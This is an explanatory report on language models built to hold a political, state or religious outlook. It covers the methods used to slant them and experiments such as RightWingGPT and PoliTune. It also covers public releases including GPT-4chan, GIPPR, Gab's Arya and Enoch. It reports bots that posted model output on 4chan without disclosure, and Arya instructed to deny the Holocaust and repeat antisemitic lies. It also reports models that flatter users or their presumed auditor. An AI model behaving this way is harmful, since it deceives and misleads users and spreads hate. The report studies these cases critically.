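# Language models built to hold an ideology: who makes them, who uses them and what they do to opinion

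## What a purpose-built model is and how it gets its outlook

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what comes next, one fragment of a word at a time. It learns to do this from enormous amounts of existing text. A chatbot is a language model that people use through a conversation window. The companies behind the best-known chatbots generally try to keep them from taking sides in politics or religion. A purpose-built model, by contrast, is a language model or chatbot whose maker deliberately gave it a political, state or religious outlook, by any technical means.

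Purpose-built models fall into three groups. Partisan models, such as Arya, the chatbot of the conservative social network Gab, promote a party or political camp. State-aligned models give a government's account of its leaders, borders and history. Religious models base their answers on the scripture and teaching of a particular faith.

Partisan and religious makers tend to justify their models by arguing that mainstream ones already have an outlook. According to *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, the companies behind Arya and Truth Search (the chatbot of Donald Trump's network, Truth Social) set out to counter the liberal bias of mainstream chatbots. Religious makers complain that mainstream models leave out faith. There is some evidence for the political complaint. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred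 Auditor* (2026) found that all six models it tested answered more like Democrats than Republicans under the usual prompts, though partly because they adjusted their answers to suit whoever they inferred was asking.

A model has a slant if its answers consistently favour one side of a contested question. The slant is deliberate if the maker intended it, and inherited if it came from general training data or ordinary training without the maker intending it. The makers of purpose-built models are in effect responding to what they see as an inherited slant with a deliberate one.

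### Where an outlook can enter

A maker can change the training data, the later rounds of training, the software around the finished model, or any combination of these. These methods would work differently for, say, a free-market party that wants a chatbot to argue against raising the minimum wage. An ordinary model, asked whether the minimum wage should rise, might answer that a rise helps low-paid workers who keep their jobs but may put others out of work, and that economists disagree about how many.

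**Pretraining data.** Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The developer runs trillions of words of web pages, books and code through the model while adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. *Olmo 3*, by Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), gives an unusually full account of the cost of training a mid-sized model from the Allen Institute for AI. Training took about 56 days, 47 of them for pretraining, on a cluster of 1,024 high-end chips, and would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) estimates that a government buying its own hardware would pay roughly $8 million to $14 million with recent chips. The most expensive models cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to estimates up to July 2026 in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*.

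A maker who wants a different outlook at this level has to train the model again, and the old outlook is hard to remove because it is spread throughout the parameters. If the party could afford this training, it would fill the training text with free-market writing, and its model would routinely mention job losses as an accepted fact.

A cheaper but less thorough method is to continue pretraining an existing model. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining Llama 2, a small model from Meta, on news articles that the Chinese state had scripted. After only 6,400 articles, the model answered questions in Chinese more favourably to China's government than the original did almost 80 percent of the time.

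**Fine-tuning** is further training of an existing model, called the base model, on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically questions with the answers the maker wants. The base model is often open-weight, meaning that anyone may download, run and alter its parameters. (A fully open model, such as Olmo 3, also comes with its training data and code.) Open weights help but are not essential, because some companies sell fine-tuning of their closed models as a service.

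Fine-tuning a model costs far less than pretraining one. For one model with four billion parameters, *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) estimates about $26,000 for pretraining and about $100 for fine-tuning on 500,000 examples. LoRA, a popular technique, lowers the cost further. It leaves the existing parameters unchanged and trains a small number of added ones (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Fine-tuning can also work with few examples. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) used sets of 50 to 200 to shift the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on subjects that the examples didn't cover.

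Fine-tuning on this small scale takes hours or days, so a maker can revise the model often. It also leaves a trace in the parameters. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the internal signals of models before and after narrow fine-tuning and finds signs of the training topic even when the models process unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training examples mostly removes those signs. After training on a couple of hundred sample answers on economics, the party's model would say "no" to the minimum wage question and give the party's reasons, however the user worded the question.

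**Training on preferences.** People, or another model, compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. Further training then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers of the preferred kind more likely. The political content comes from the raters and the instructions they follow. Human raters have to be paid, while machine ratings require little more than computing time. All of Olmo 3's training after pretraining took about nine days, including several runs of each stage to find good settings.

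This layer can produce a slant that is hard to notice. Suppose the party's raters accept any balanced answer on the minimum wage but always prefer one that opens with a corner shop that had to close. The model would still give both sides, but it would start with the shop and leave the worker whose pay rose until the last line.

A **system prompt** is a set of standing instructions that the operator places before every conversation. Unlike pretraining, fine-tuning and preference training, it does not change the model's parameters, so someone who downloads the model will not find a slant that came from the prompt. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes a hierarchy in which the model's developer writes the first instructions, the company that deploys the model adds its own, and both take precedence over what the user types. Users normally see neither set of instructions,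 and the deploying company may not see the developer's. Writing a system prompt costs almost nothing, and changing one takes minutes.

A party might write a system prompt such as "You advise voters and favour market solutions." In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) told a range of models to act as a left-wing or right-wing political consultant, then asked them yes-or-no political questions. Most models, including GPT-4.1, barely changed their answers, and spelling out positions on nine issues in the system prompt hardly helped. Putting sample questions with slanted answers in the user's message had more effect. But the newest models in the system-prompt tests, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, did shift clearly, and yes-or-no answers are a poor measure of a chatbot that writes paragraphs. The failures probably reflect the limits of older and smaller models more than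 the limits of system prompts.

With **retrieval**, the software searches a chosen library or the web for passages close to the user's question, and the model writes its answer from them. The model's parameters don't change. The maker pays for a document collection and a search index, and can add or delete a document in minutes. The party would load its own policy papers. Its chatbot's answer on the minimum wage would then include figures and links, all from one side, and would look better researched than the original survey.

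The evidence on how well this works is mixed. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, asked four models which country various disputed territories belong to. When the models retrieved articles from one claimant's state media, their answers shifted towards that country's claims, and the shift was largest when the articles were in English and meant for foreign readers. Truth Search cited a handful of conservative outlets in reply to every question that Brookings asked, but it still scored left of centre on two political quizzes. The most likely explanation is that the sources had little to do with the questions. A query about public funding for broadcasters, for example, brought up an article on Trump at the United Nations, among other things. If the sources contain nothing on the minimum wage, the answer comes from the base model and reflects its usual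 views.

**Output filters** check each draft answer before the user sees it. A program matches the draft against a list of banned terms, or a second model grades it, and the software blocks or replaces any draft that fails. A filter costs less than any kind of training, is quick to change and can't be detected by inspecting the model's parameters. It mostly removes content. If a draft supported a higher minimum wage, the party's users would never see it and would get an apology or a change of subject instead.

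Refusals can also come from training. Google's Gemini declined to answer the questions in Brookings' quizzes no matter how often the testers pressed it, but a user can't tell from a refusal which layer produced it.

### Why deliberate and inherited slant are hard to separate

A model's answers are weak evidence of whether its maker intended its slant. Two chatbots could argue against a higher minimum wage in nearly the same words, one because a political party fine-tuned it and the other because its raters happened to like cautious economics.

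Researchers disagree about where inherited slant comes from. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three openly documented models. Most documents had no political leaning. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by between 1.7 and 6.3 to one, with the widest gap in a fine-tuning set. The models' positions on eight policy issues correlated strongly with those in the data, in most cases even before post-training. The study can't establish that the data caused the positions, though that is the natural reading.

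Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about national bias. They tested seven open-weight models before and after the training that follows pretraining, asking which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a made-up incident. With pretraining only, six of the seven models were close to neutral. After the later training, six of the seven had shifted in the direction their maker's home country would suggest, with Western models moving against China and most Chinese models towards it. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from roughly neutral to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

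That number is striking, but it comes from one model. None of the other Chinese models ended up clearly pro-China, and with only seven makers the overall pattern could be chance. Models fresh from pretraining are also bad at answering questions. Rozado, in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, likewise found such models neutral on average, but warned that their answers were often incoherent, which might hide a leaning. Both accounts may well be right, with pretraining supplying a leaning that later training brings out. Consistent with this, *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) found that models trained to follow instructions generally leaned further left than those without such training, though its measures were unstable.

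Even if a model's political leaning comes entirely from later training, the people who chose the training material may not have chosen the politics. Rozado suggests that a leaning may be an unintended by-product of the raters' instructions or of prevailing cultural norms. Graham and colleagues found a political shift even after fine-tuning on 50 examples of workplace advice in the style of a human-resources consultant, so a company could give an HR assistant a political leaning without intending to.

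Sometimes a model's slant comes from text that was written to persuade, though the model's developer had no such intent. Waight and colleagues matched 3.1 million documents in a public training collection, 1.64 percent of its Chinese-language part, to text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. The share of official media can be far larger in smaller languages. Li and colleagues traced 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages in another collection to various countries' state media, with more than half of those pages coming from outlets under state control. A model that inherits its slant from such articles, collected along with the rest of the web, is not purpose-built.

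The hardest cases are models whose makers deliberately change their outlook and call the result neutral. Under a Trump administration order on government purchasing, models should be "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". Brookings points out that the order includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the ideological biases. A maker who trained those ideas out of a model could sincerely claim to have removed a slant, but anyone who regards them as ordinary social science would say the maker had added one. There is no neutral standpoint from which to settle this disagreement, because moderation is itself a position.

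*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a milder case. The developers of this multilingual model filter Russian state propaganda out of its pretraining data because, they say, Russian law suppresses opposing views and so skews the Russian-language web on certain topics. The filtering is a deliberate political choice, but calling the model purpose-built would be a stretch, because the developers wanted to reduce one government's influence without substituting another's.

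Telling whether a model is purpose-built requires evidence about its maker, such as a public statement of aims, the text of a system prompt or the examples used in fine-tuning. If a maker instructs a model to favour one side, the model is purpose-built even if the maker claims to be neutral. Lopsided answers may reflect a real slant, but on their own they don't show where it came from.

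## Training experiments: how little it takes to give a model a political side

Several research groups have given a model a political outlook to see how much data and money it takes. Almost all of them fine-tuned an existing model.

### RightWingGPT and its companions

In early 2023 David Rozado, a data scientist in New Zealand, gave ChatGPT 15 political quizzes. Fourteen placed it on the left and one in the centre. He then built a model called RightWingGPT. *Danger in the Machine* (Rozado 2023), a brief for the conservative Manhattan Institute, lists the views he wanted it to hold, including support for traditional family values, low taxes, a strong military and giving up some civil liberties for protection from crime and terrorism. His announcement, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT*, describes these views as roughly a mirror image of ChatGPT's.

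Rozado fine-tuned Davinci, a model in OpenAI's GPT-3 family, through OpenAI's paid service. His training set contained 354 right-leaning answers to quiz questions and a few hundred longer answers to political questions, partly inspired by conservative writers such as Thomas Sowell and Roger Scruton. The Manhattan Institute brief gives the number of longer answers as 224, while *The Crazy Years*, a forum thread that quotes the original announcement, gives 489. By either count he began with fewer than 900 examples, though he then had another model reword the questions to produce more. The computing for all the trials, training and testing cost less than $300.

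RightWingGPT consistently scored right of centre on quizzes that Rozado had kept out of the training set. But he compared it with ChatGPT rather than with Davinci before fine-tuning, so the results don't show exactly how far the training moved the model. Political quizzes also tend to cover the same issues, which makes a new quiz a fairly easy test.

Two models were called RightWingGPT, which has caused some confusion about whether the public could ever use it. Rozado showed the first only to selected people in a private demonstration. The second came out of a project with Steve McIntosh, who runs the Institute for Cultural Evolution, a think tank. According to Fox News' *Get ready for RightWingGPT and LeftWingGPT*, they planned a system that would answer every question three times, from the right, from the left and from a position that tried to combine the two.

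For this system Rozado fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a newer OpenAI model, on far more text:

- RightWingGPT used 31,848 passages from magazines such as *National Review*, from books by conservative writers and from answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo had itself generated.
- LeftWingGPT used 34,434 passages, with *The Atlantic* and *The New Yorker* among the sources.
- DepolarizingGPT used 14,293 longer passages, drawn from the think tank's material, a book by McIntosh and more generated answers.

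On 11 political quizzes, the left-wing and right-wing models moved to their intended sides, and DepolarizingGPT landed nearer the centre. All three were available on a public website. Training the left-wing and right-wing models cost about $2,000 in total, according to the press article *How Chatbots became Political*.

A model can score near the centre because its answers are moderate or because its left-wing and right-wing answers cancel out. Rozado judged that DepolarizingGPT's answers were moderate. More recent work suggests that even-handedness is harder to train than partisanship, which only requires examples from one side. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) rewards a model for treating paired political requests alike in tone and helpfulness. The method needed both rewards, because with the tone reward alone the model drifted towards hedging and refusing,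 and with the helpfulness reward alone it argued uncritically for whatever position the user requested.

### PoliTune and OpinionGPT

Rozado depended on OpenAI's service, so the company could have refused to train his models, but nobody can block the training of an open-weight model. In 2024, *PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda) fine-tuned two open-weight models, Llama 3 8B from Meta and Mistral 7B from the French company Mistral, to make left-leaning and right-leaning versions of each.

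The training posts for the right-leaning versions came from Truth Social, and those for the left-leaning versions came from Democratic-leaning forums on Reddit. A much larger model, Llama 3 70B, removed posts that were irrelevant or didn't fit the ideology. It then wrote a question for each remaining post, with the post as the answer. The result was about 9,000 question-and-answer pairs for the right and 11,000 for the left.

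Social media posts are often badly written, so the team also made smaller sets of cleaner examples, 2,800 for the right and 2,300 for the left. For each question, the large model wrote one answer with the intended slant and one against it, and the team used these pairs for preference training. In one right-leaning example, the question is how to find credible sources. The preferred answer recommends the Heritage Foundation, Fox News and Breitbart, and the rejected one recommends cross-checking several outlets and fact-checking sites. Training on such examples could change which sources a model recommends as well as which opinions it gives.

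The team kept costs down by using LoRA. Reda said in Brown University's article *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned to reflect specific political ideologies* that the aim was to see whether someone could override a model's costly training in about a day on a laptop. The paper reports using a single Nvidia A40, a data-centre graphics card, which is more than a laptop but still very little equipment.

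The researchers had GPT-4 score the slant of the models' answers from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right). They also gave the models the Political Compass, a quiz with an economic axis and a social one, though its value for testing models is disputed. Both measures moved in the intended direction as training went on. Fine-tuning on raw text, without matching questions, worked poorly. The GPT-4 scores are weak evidence because the paper lists only five prompts, one of them twice, and all of them ask directly about the model's ideology, a party or a politician. The Political Compass at least covers a range of issues.

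Humboldt University of Berlin's *OpinionGPT* is a version of Llama 2 tuned separately for 11 biases, covering politics, gender, age and geography. For each bias, its developers used only texts written by people from the matching group, whatever those texts argued. On the demonstration site, a visitor types a question, picks a bias and gets an answer to match. A model trained this way may pick up a group's style and favourite subjects along with its politics, so its answers probably imitate left-wing or right-wing writers more than they follow a party line.

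These projects show that one researcher or a small team can give a model a political side, for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars by Rozado's figures. They don't show demand for such models, because a public demonstration site isn't evidence of regular use. Products such as Gab's Arya are a better guide to demand. The experiments also didn't test whether the models change anyone's mind. Reda told Brown University that testing this was the team's next step.

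### How far the slant spreads

Experiments on narrower training sets suggest that a maker usually doesn't need examples for every political issue to give a model a political side.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four small open-weight models on one topic at a time, such as crime, race or immigration. They compared the left-tuned and right-tuned versions and found that about 4 percent of the models' neurons (their basic computing units) differed strongly whichever topic the training had covered. Under 1 percent differed strongly only when the training covered a particular topic. When they copied the activity of the general neurons from a right-tuned model into the original, the original's answers moved right across topics. Copying the activity of the topic-specific neurons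 mainly affected answers on that topic.

This suggests that the models store something like a general political leaning, which training on a single issue can shift. But the neurons are only part of the explanation. Freezing the general group during fine-tuning reduced the spread to other topics by about 20 percent on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, it roughly halved the spread after training on crime but hardly changed it after training on science.

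Graham and colleagues used much less material, and the effect spread more widely. They wrote 200 questions on economics and had a model answer each one in a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced version. The answers were in dry academic prose and never mentioned parties or politicians. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on one version at a time, asked it questions on other subjects, and had another model score the political lean of its answers from 0 to 1. On average, the right-leaning version moved the answers 0.19 to the right and the left-leaning version moved them 0.17 to the left. Answers shifted on criminal justice, the environment and even holiday planning, but hardly at all on questions such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing. The model trained on the balanced version also ended up to the right of the original model, so a maker can shift a model's politics with examples that look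 neutral. Training on musical taste, with country music on one side and pop, indie and hip-hop on the other, had a similar effect.

The same team compared fine-tuning with a system prompt containing five of the training examples. The prompt produced most of fine-tuning's shift on economics, but generally much less of it on other subjects. A prompt could therefore be enough for a maker who cares about one issue, while fine-tuning would also slant the model's answers on subjects the maker never wrote about.

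The training could also carry the slant further than the maker wants. On 85 leading prompts about hard-right views, the original GPT-4.1 scored 0.09 for extreme content, and after the right-leaning economics training it scored 0.28. Its score on a matching set of hard-left prompts also rose, from 0.11 to 0.31. Becoming more conservative shouldn't raise the hard-left score, so some of the change is probably a greater willingness to go along with leading questions, whatever their politics.

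The size of the effect varies with the model and the training data. In Google's open-weight Gemma 3 12B, the same economics training moved answers by only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. Mixing an equal amount of ordinary assistant text into the training set roughly halved the left-trained GPT-4.1's shift, which was still detectable in all ten subject areas outside economics. The right-trained version kept a detectable shift in only two of the ten.

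The direction of the change isn't always predictable either. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two copies of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B on about 100 examples each, one to name teams from the American South as its favourites and the other to name teams from coastal states. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal, but both copies' political answers shifted in much the same way, towards more support for gun rights and for abortion. The original model's answers were usually that it had no opinions, and the training may simply have trained both copies to express some. Team names are also a much weaker political signal than paragraphs of free-market economics, so the two results don't really conflict.

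A slant can also affect how a model treats the people it talks to. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) had simulated users argue with models for five turns and counted how often the models accepted their arguments. The models accepted left-wing users' arguments more often than right-wing users', even when both defended the same position for different reasons. For instance, a left-wing user might oppose a tax rise because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user because the state is overreaching.

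The team then fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen 3 on articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI, using the same 52,304 subjects for both. After the Wikipedia training, the smaller model accepted left-wing users' arguments 13.1 percentage points more often than right-wing users'. After the Grokipedia training, it accepted them 1.2 points less often. In the larger model, the gap was 8.6 points after the Wikipedia training and 0.1 after the Grokipedia training. Because both versions went through the same process, the difference must come from the text. The experiment shows that training on encyclopedia articles can change whose arguments a model accepts, which a political quiz wouldn't detect. It used far more training data than Graham and colleagues did, so it isn't evidence that a few examples are enough.

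Small training sets may work because the model already has the political knowledge it needs. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, examined Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training meant to make it safe and useful. The distinction between the two parties' outlooks was still present inside the model afterwards, but it no longer influenced the answers much. If other models are similar, fine-tuning only has to restore that influence. Tam studied a single small model, so this remains a hypothesis.

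### Accuracy, coherence and rewording

Giving a model a political side doesn't seem to make it much worse at unrelated tasks. Graham and colleagues' politically tuned models scored within one percentage point of the original on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Of all their models, only one trained on false claims about food safety did much worse, losing 16 points. But a maths test doesn't measure accuracy on political facts. One of the economics-trained models produced the claim that genes explain 70 to 80 percent of the gap between Black and white Americans' IQ scores. Graham and colleagues treat this claim as pseudoscience, and the original model's output rejected it.

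The quality of the writing depends heavily on the training examples. In *PoliTune*, models trained on social media posts gave short answers in lower case, and one left-tuned model called itself a libertarian and then broke off into an unrelated phrase. Models trained on the cleaner examples wrote full, organised paragraphs. *ParliaBench* (2025) fine-tuned five models on speeches from the British parliament. All five came closer to the politics of the speaker they were imitating, but two improved on some measures of quality and got worse on others. Terry's models often couldn't explain their own ratings, and one rated its support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, then wrote that the rating should have been 9.

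Most of the evidence on how rewording a prompt affects a model's answers comes from ordinary models. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) found that small models often changed individual answers when the wording changed and larger ones rarely did, but the overall political pattern stayed nearly the same in both. Small models are also the cheapest to fine-tune, so a low-budget partisan chatbot might contradict itself when a prompt is reworded and still lean the same way overall.

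The evidence is less direct for deliberately slanted models. The shifts that Graham and colleagues measured in free answers also appeared when the model had to choose between two fixed options, so they don't depend on one question format. The shifts were much smaller on a separate set of opinion-survey questions, where the model's partisan score moved from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training.

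## Partisan chatbots released to the public

Since 2022, several people and companies have released chatbots with a political outlook to the public. Nearly all the documented cases are American, and nearly all are right-wing. What happened to each chatbot depended largely on who controlled its underlying model. A maker who rents a model or stores it on someone else's site can suddenly lose access to it, but nobody can recall copies that users have already downloaded.

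### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, published a video about a model he called GPT-4chan and judged "good, in a terrible sense". He had fine-tuned the open-weight model GPT-J on posts from /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, where racist, antisemitic and misogynist posts are common. The training set held more than 134 million posts, according to *Automated Trolling*, a paper on the case.

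Kilcher then had bots post the model's output on /pol/ without disclosing that they were bots. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, reported that they made over 30,000 posts in a few days, including 15,000 in one 24-hour period. Kilcher said in the video that those 15,000 were more than a tenth of the board's posts that day. The board's users were confused at first but soon recognized the bots by how much they posted.

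Kilcher also put the model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Its documentation strongly advised against using it in the real world without strict limits, although Kilcher had just let it post on a forum. Hugging Face at first allowed downloads but disabled the feature for trying the model on its page. The company's chief executive defended that decision in a public thread, KCramer's *Decision to Post*. He called the 4chan experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but argued that researchers could learn from the model, since text from 4chan sometimes ends up in other models' training data.

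The critics in the thread weren't satisfied. Hugging Face rushed out a feature for restricting access, applied it to GPT-4chan and soon disabled downloads altogether. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and one of them had put a copy on the Internet Archive.

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a medical doctor and AI safety researcher, was one of the first critics in the thread. She argued that no ethics board would have let Kilcher expose forum users, many of them teenagers, to such posts without their consent. Kilcher challenged her to name one concrete harm that GPT-J or the older GPT-2 couldn't have caused equally well. He told the news site The Verge that the project was a prank, and in remarks reproduced by the AI Incident Database, he said that nobody on 4chan "was even a bit hurt by this". Hundreds of AI researchers later signed a statement condemning the deployment.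 Kilcher had a point that others could have built the same thing, but they no longer needed to once he had released his model.

He also claimed that GPT-4chan was more truthful than GPT-3, because it scored slightly higher on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The Gradient points out that all the models in the comparison did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice part. Training on 4chan posts may have raised the score only by making the model's answers more random.

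Unlike the makers of the later releases, Kilcher had no cause to promote with GPT-4chan. He chose the data for its outlook, so the model counts as purpose-built, but it imitated a community, as OpinionGPT does, and followed no party line.

### GIPPR

Jeff Bermant, the founder of TUSK, a web browser marketed to conservatives, tried ChatGPT soon after its release in November 2022. He disliked its answers on culture-war questions, such as whether primary schools should teach about gender identity. His team spent a few months on a conservative version and released it in 2023 under the name GIPPR, after Ronald Reagan's nickname.

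In Fox Business' *New conservative AI chatbot drops, named after President Reagan*, Bermant said that conservatives were subject to a "cancel culture that now includes AI". He described GIPPR as centre-right, not far-right, acknowledged conservatives disagree among themselves, and said he was open to building a chatbot with no bias.

When Fox Business asked GIPPR about Joe Biden, then president, the chatbot answered that it didn't view him favourably and called him a figurehead for the progressive left. It praised Donald Trump for protecting the borders and creating jobs. Asked about gender identity in schools, it first gave what reads like a standard ChatGPT refusal, saying it wasn't an AI's place to comment, but then took the conservative position that schools should teach anatomy and biology and leave the rest to parents.

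Fox Business reports that GIPPR ran on ChatGPT technology and that the team "trained" it, but doesn't explain how. Its answers repeatedly included "as a right conservative AI" or a similar phrase. Models often write like that when a system prompt assigns them a role, so the slant may have come from a prompt rather than training.

GIPPR closed after about a month. In Fox Business' *OpenAI forces shutdown of conservative ChatGPT-powered AI bot, creator claims*, TUSK said OpenAI had found the chatbot in breach of its policies on "deceptive activity and coordinated inauthentic behavior". That charge would be surprising, because GIPPR announced its politics in its answers. Bermant said OpenAI acted because it wanted its products to keep a left-wing bias. OpenAI hadn't replied when the article appeared, so the only account of its reasons comes from TUSK, the company it cut off.

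GIPPR's story continued after this, though accounts of it often stop here. In a November 2023 press release, TUSK (2023) announced that the chatbot was available in its browser and on its search site without an account. TUSK's *AI Search Engine With Free Speech* (2024) announced its addition to the company's Android and iPhone apps. The 2024 announcement claims a "focus on neutrality" but also says that GIPPR gives priority to conservative output. TUSK seems to use "neutrality" to mean that users can choose, since its search engine also lets them filter results to left, centre or right.

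TUSK released a new version in June 2025. TUSK's *Gippr AI Chatbot* (2025) lists its training data as speeches by conservative thinkers, papers from right-leaning think tanks and content from conservative media. By this account, TUSK had moved from adapting ChatGPT to training on its own collection, but the announcement doesn't name the base model, so it's unclear whether the company still depends on a supplier that could end its access. TUSK was still advertising GIPPR as "the truthful chatbot" that September (TUSK, 2025).

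### Gab's characters and Arya

Gab is a social network popular with the American far right. Before it had a chatbot, its founder, Andrew Torba, published a post attacking OpenAI's "woke" outlook and calling for a Christian AI to counter it. The blogger Tim Boucher discussed the post at the time. Gab launched a chatbot platform, Gab AI, in early 2024. The Daily Dot, an online newspaper, quoted Gab's promise of an AI that "reflects your Christian values".

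In *Gab's Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust*, a report for Wired, Gilbert counted 91 characters on the platform a month after launch. They included Donald Trump, Adolf Hitler and Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber. Gab labelled some characters as parodies, but not Trump or Hitler. Several characters questioned whether the Holocaust happened. The platform also had left-leaning characters, including Joe Biden, and users could create their own with "whatever bias and worldview they want". The ability to create characters suggests that each one was a set of instructions given to a shared model.

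Arya was the default chatbot. When prompted to reveal its instructions, it listed, among others, "You believe the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated" and "You are against vaccines." Chatbots sometimes invent instructions when people ask for them, so such a list normally proves little, but Torba did not deny that Arya had been given these instructions. In his reply to Wired, which downes.ca reproduces, he called the platform "unbiased and uncensored in that it allows various views to be presented", including views that dispute mainstream accounts.

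His defence has some merit for the platform as a whole, since a user who wanted a Biden chatbot could have one. It's much weaker for Arya, the default chatbot, because users who opened Gab AI without choosing a chatbot got one with a built-in position on the Holocaust.

Little else about Arya's design is public. FCAS's *Gab AI*, an article from an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, says that Gab trained the model on posts from its own network, but later says that there is no public information about the training. The second statement is safer, because instructions like those Arya listed could have produced its slant without any training on Gab's posts, though Gab may have used both instructions and posts.

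In July 2025 Gab took Arya to a much larger audience by letting users of X (formerly Twitter) tag Gab AI's account in a post and get a public reply. FCAS counted tens of thousands of replies within weeks. The examples it published include claims that Jews control the media and that the Hamas attack on Israel of 7 October 2023 was staged. The Antisemitism Research Center, part of another campaign group, found Arya endorsing the medieval lie that Jews murder Christian children. Both groups were looking for antisemitism and chose the worst answers they found, but the answers are real and are what one would expect from Arya's instructions.

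Torba has stated his political intention more clearly than most chatbot makers. The Antisemitism Research Center quotes him as aiming to counter the "liberal/globalist/talmudic/satanic worldview" of mainstream chatbots. When Grok, the chatbot built into X, produced a burst of antisemitic posts that month and its developers apologised, Torba told Gab's users that Arya produced such output "not as a temporary bug, but as a foundational feature". He also boasted that Arya was the only model to land consistently in the right-wing part of the Political Compass.

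### Truth Search

Trump Media & Technology Group, the company behind Truth Social, launched Truth Search in August 2025. It runs on the retrieval engine of Perplexity, an AI search company. Like Gab, the company said it wanted to counter liberal bias, but its design is far less ambitious than Gab's. The visible slant is in the short list of conservative sources.

Renting an existing model and limiting its sources is quick and requires no training. It also leaves the model's underlying tendencies in place, which is consistent with the left-of-centre quiz scores that Brookings recorded. Truth Social seems mainly to have limited its chatbot's sources, whereas Gab gave its chatbot opinions.

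### Neo and Enoch

Mike Adams, who calls himself the Health Ranger, runs Natural News, a network of websites that promotes alternative medicine and conspiracy theories, and Brighteon, a video platform. In late 2023 he announced a chatbot that people could download and run on their own computers. The surgeon David Gorski quotes the announcement at length in *A quack is launching his own AI chatbot in 2024* (2023), a post on the blog Respectful Insolence. Adams argued that Google, Wikipedia and the drug industry were suppressing knowledge about health and nutrition, and that they could not control a model running offline. He planned to start from open-source systems and add millions of documents by more than 1,000 authors.

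Gorski doubted that Adams's chatbot would amount to much. He thought millions of documents were too few to train one and wondered whether Adams would just relabel an old search tool as AI. Building a model from scratch does take far more text than that, but Adams was starting from an existing model, and a few hundred examples can be enough to change how such a model answers. Gorski also worried that Adams would be the first of many to build chatbots around their own pseudoscience, and that concern has proved more accurate.

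Adams's first model, Neo, came out in 2024. In the opinion article *How Conspiracy Theorists Found Their AI Soulmate*, Kremidas-Courtney writes that it was trained on more than 100,000 Natural News articles. He says in one passage that Adams's supporters trained it, and in another that Adams released it. He also writes that Neo always affirms what its users believe and helps them draft anti-vaccine petitions. He may be right, but he doesn't quote any of Neo's answers or describe a test.

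The later model, Enoch, is better documented, though only by its maker. In posts on Brighteon's Telegram channel in November 2025, Adams said it has 12 billion parameters and was trained on over 10,000 books and hundreds of millions of pages of articles, interviews and transcripts. He said it cost about $2 million and took two years of his own time. The dollar figure is around a thousand times what Rozado spent on his left-wing and right-wing models. Adams gives no breakdown, but collecting and preparing so much text could account for a good part of the spending.

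Enoch is free to download and runs without an internet connection. One company sells phones and laptops with it already installed, and Adams says it runs on them without a graphics chip at five or six word fragments a second, about as fast as most people read. OpenAI could close GIPPR and Hugging Face could at least stop distributing GPT-4chan, but no one can remotely shut down a copy of Enoch on somebody's phone. Adams, who wrote that "NO ONE can stop you," regards this as the model's main purpose.

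Enoch's politics are closer to Adams's own than to the Republican Party's. Adams says it beats ChatGPT on subjects including "toxicity of pharmaceuticals and vaccines", and distrust of vaccines is now a political position in the United States. But in the same series of posts, he attacked Trump for promoting weight-loss drugs and called for open-source AI to replace every member of Congress.

### Uncensored AI and the screenshot route

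Some makers advertise a lack of restrictions rather than a political programme. In 2023 Defense Distributed, the gun-rights company led by Cody Wilson, released GatGPT, a chatbot trained on firearms data without the usual safety filters. The company promoted it as a "Digital Second Amendment" tool, a reference to the constitutional right to bear arms. OECD's *Defense Distributed Launches 'GatGPT', an Unfiltered Firearms-Focused AI Chatbot* (2023) lists it as a possible hazard and records no harm.

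Uncensored AI takes the same approach to every subject. The entrepreneurs Jason Dick and Troy Weber founded it in Omaha, Nebraska, in February 2023. In its App Store listing, it describes its answers as "biased to reality" and its mission as upholding the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Customers complain in their reviews there that other chatbots lecture users or treat them like children, and many people with no interest in conspiracy theories would agree.

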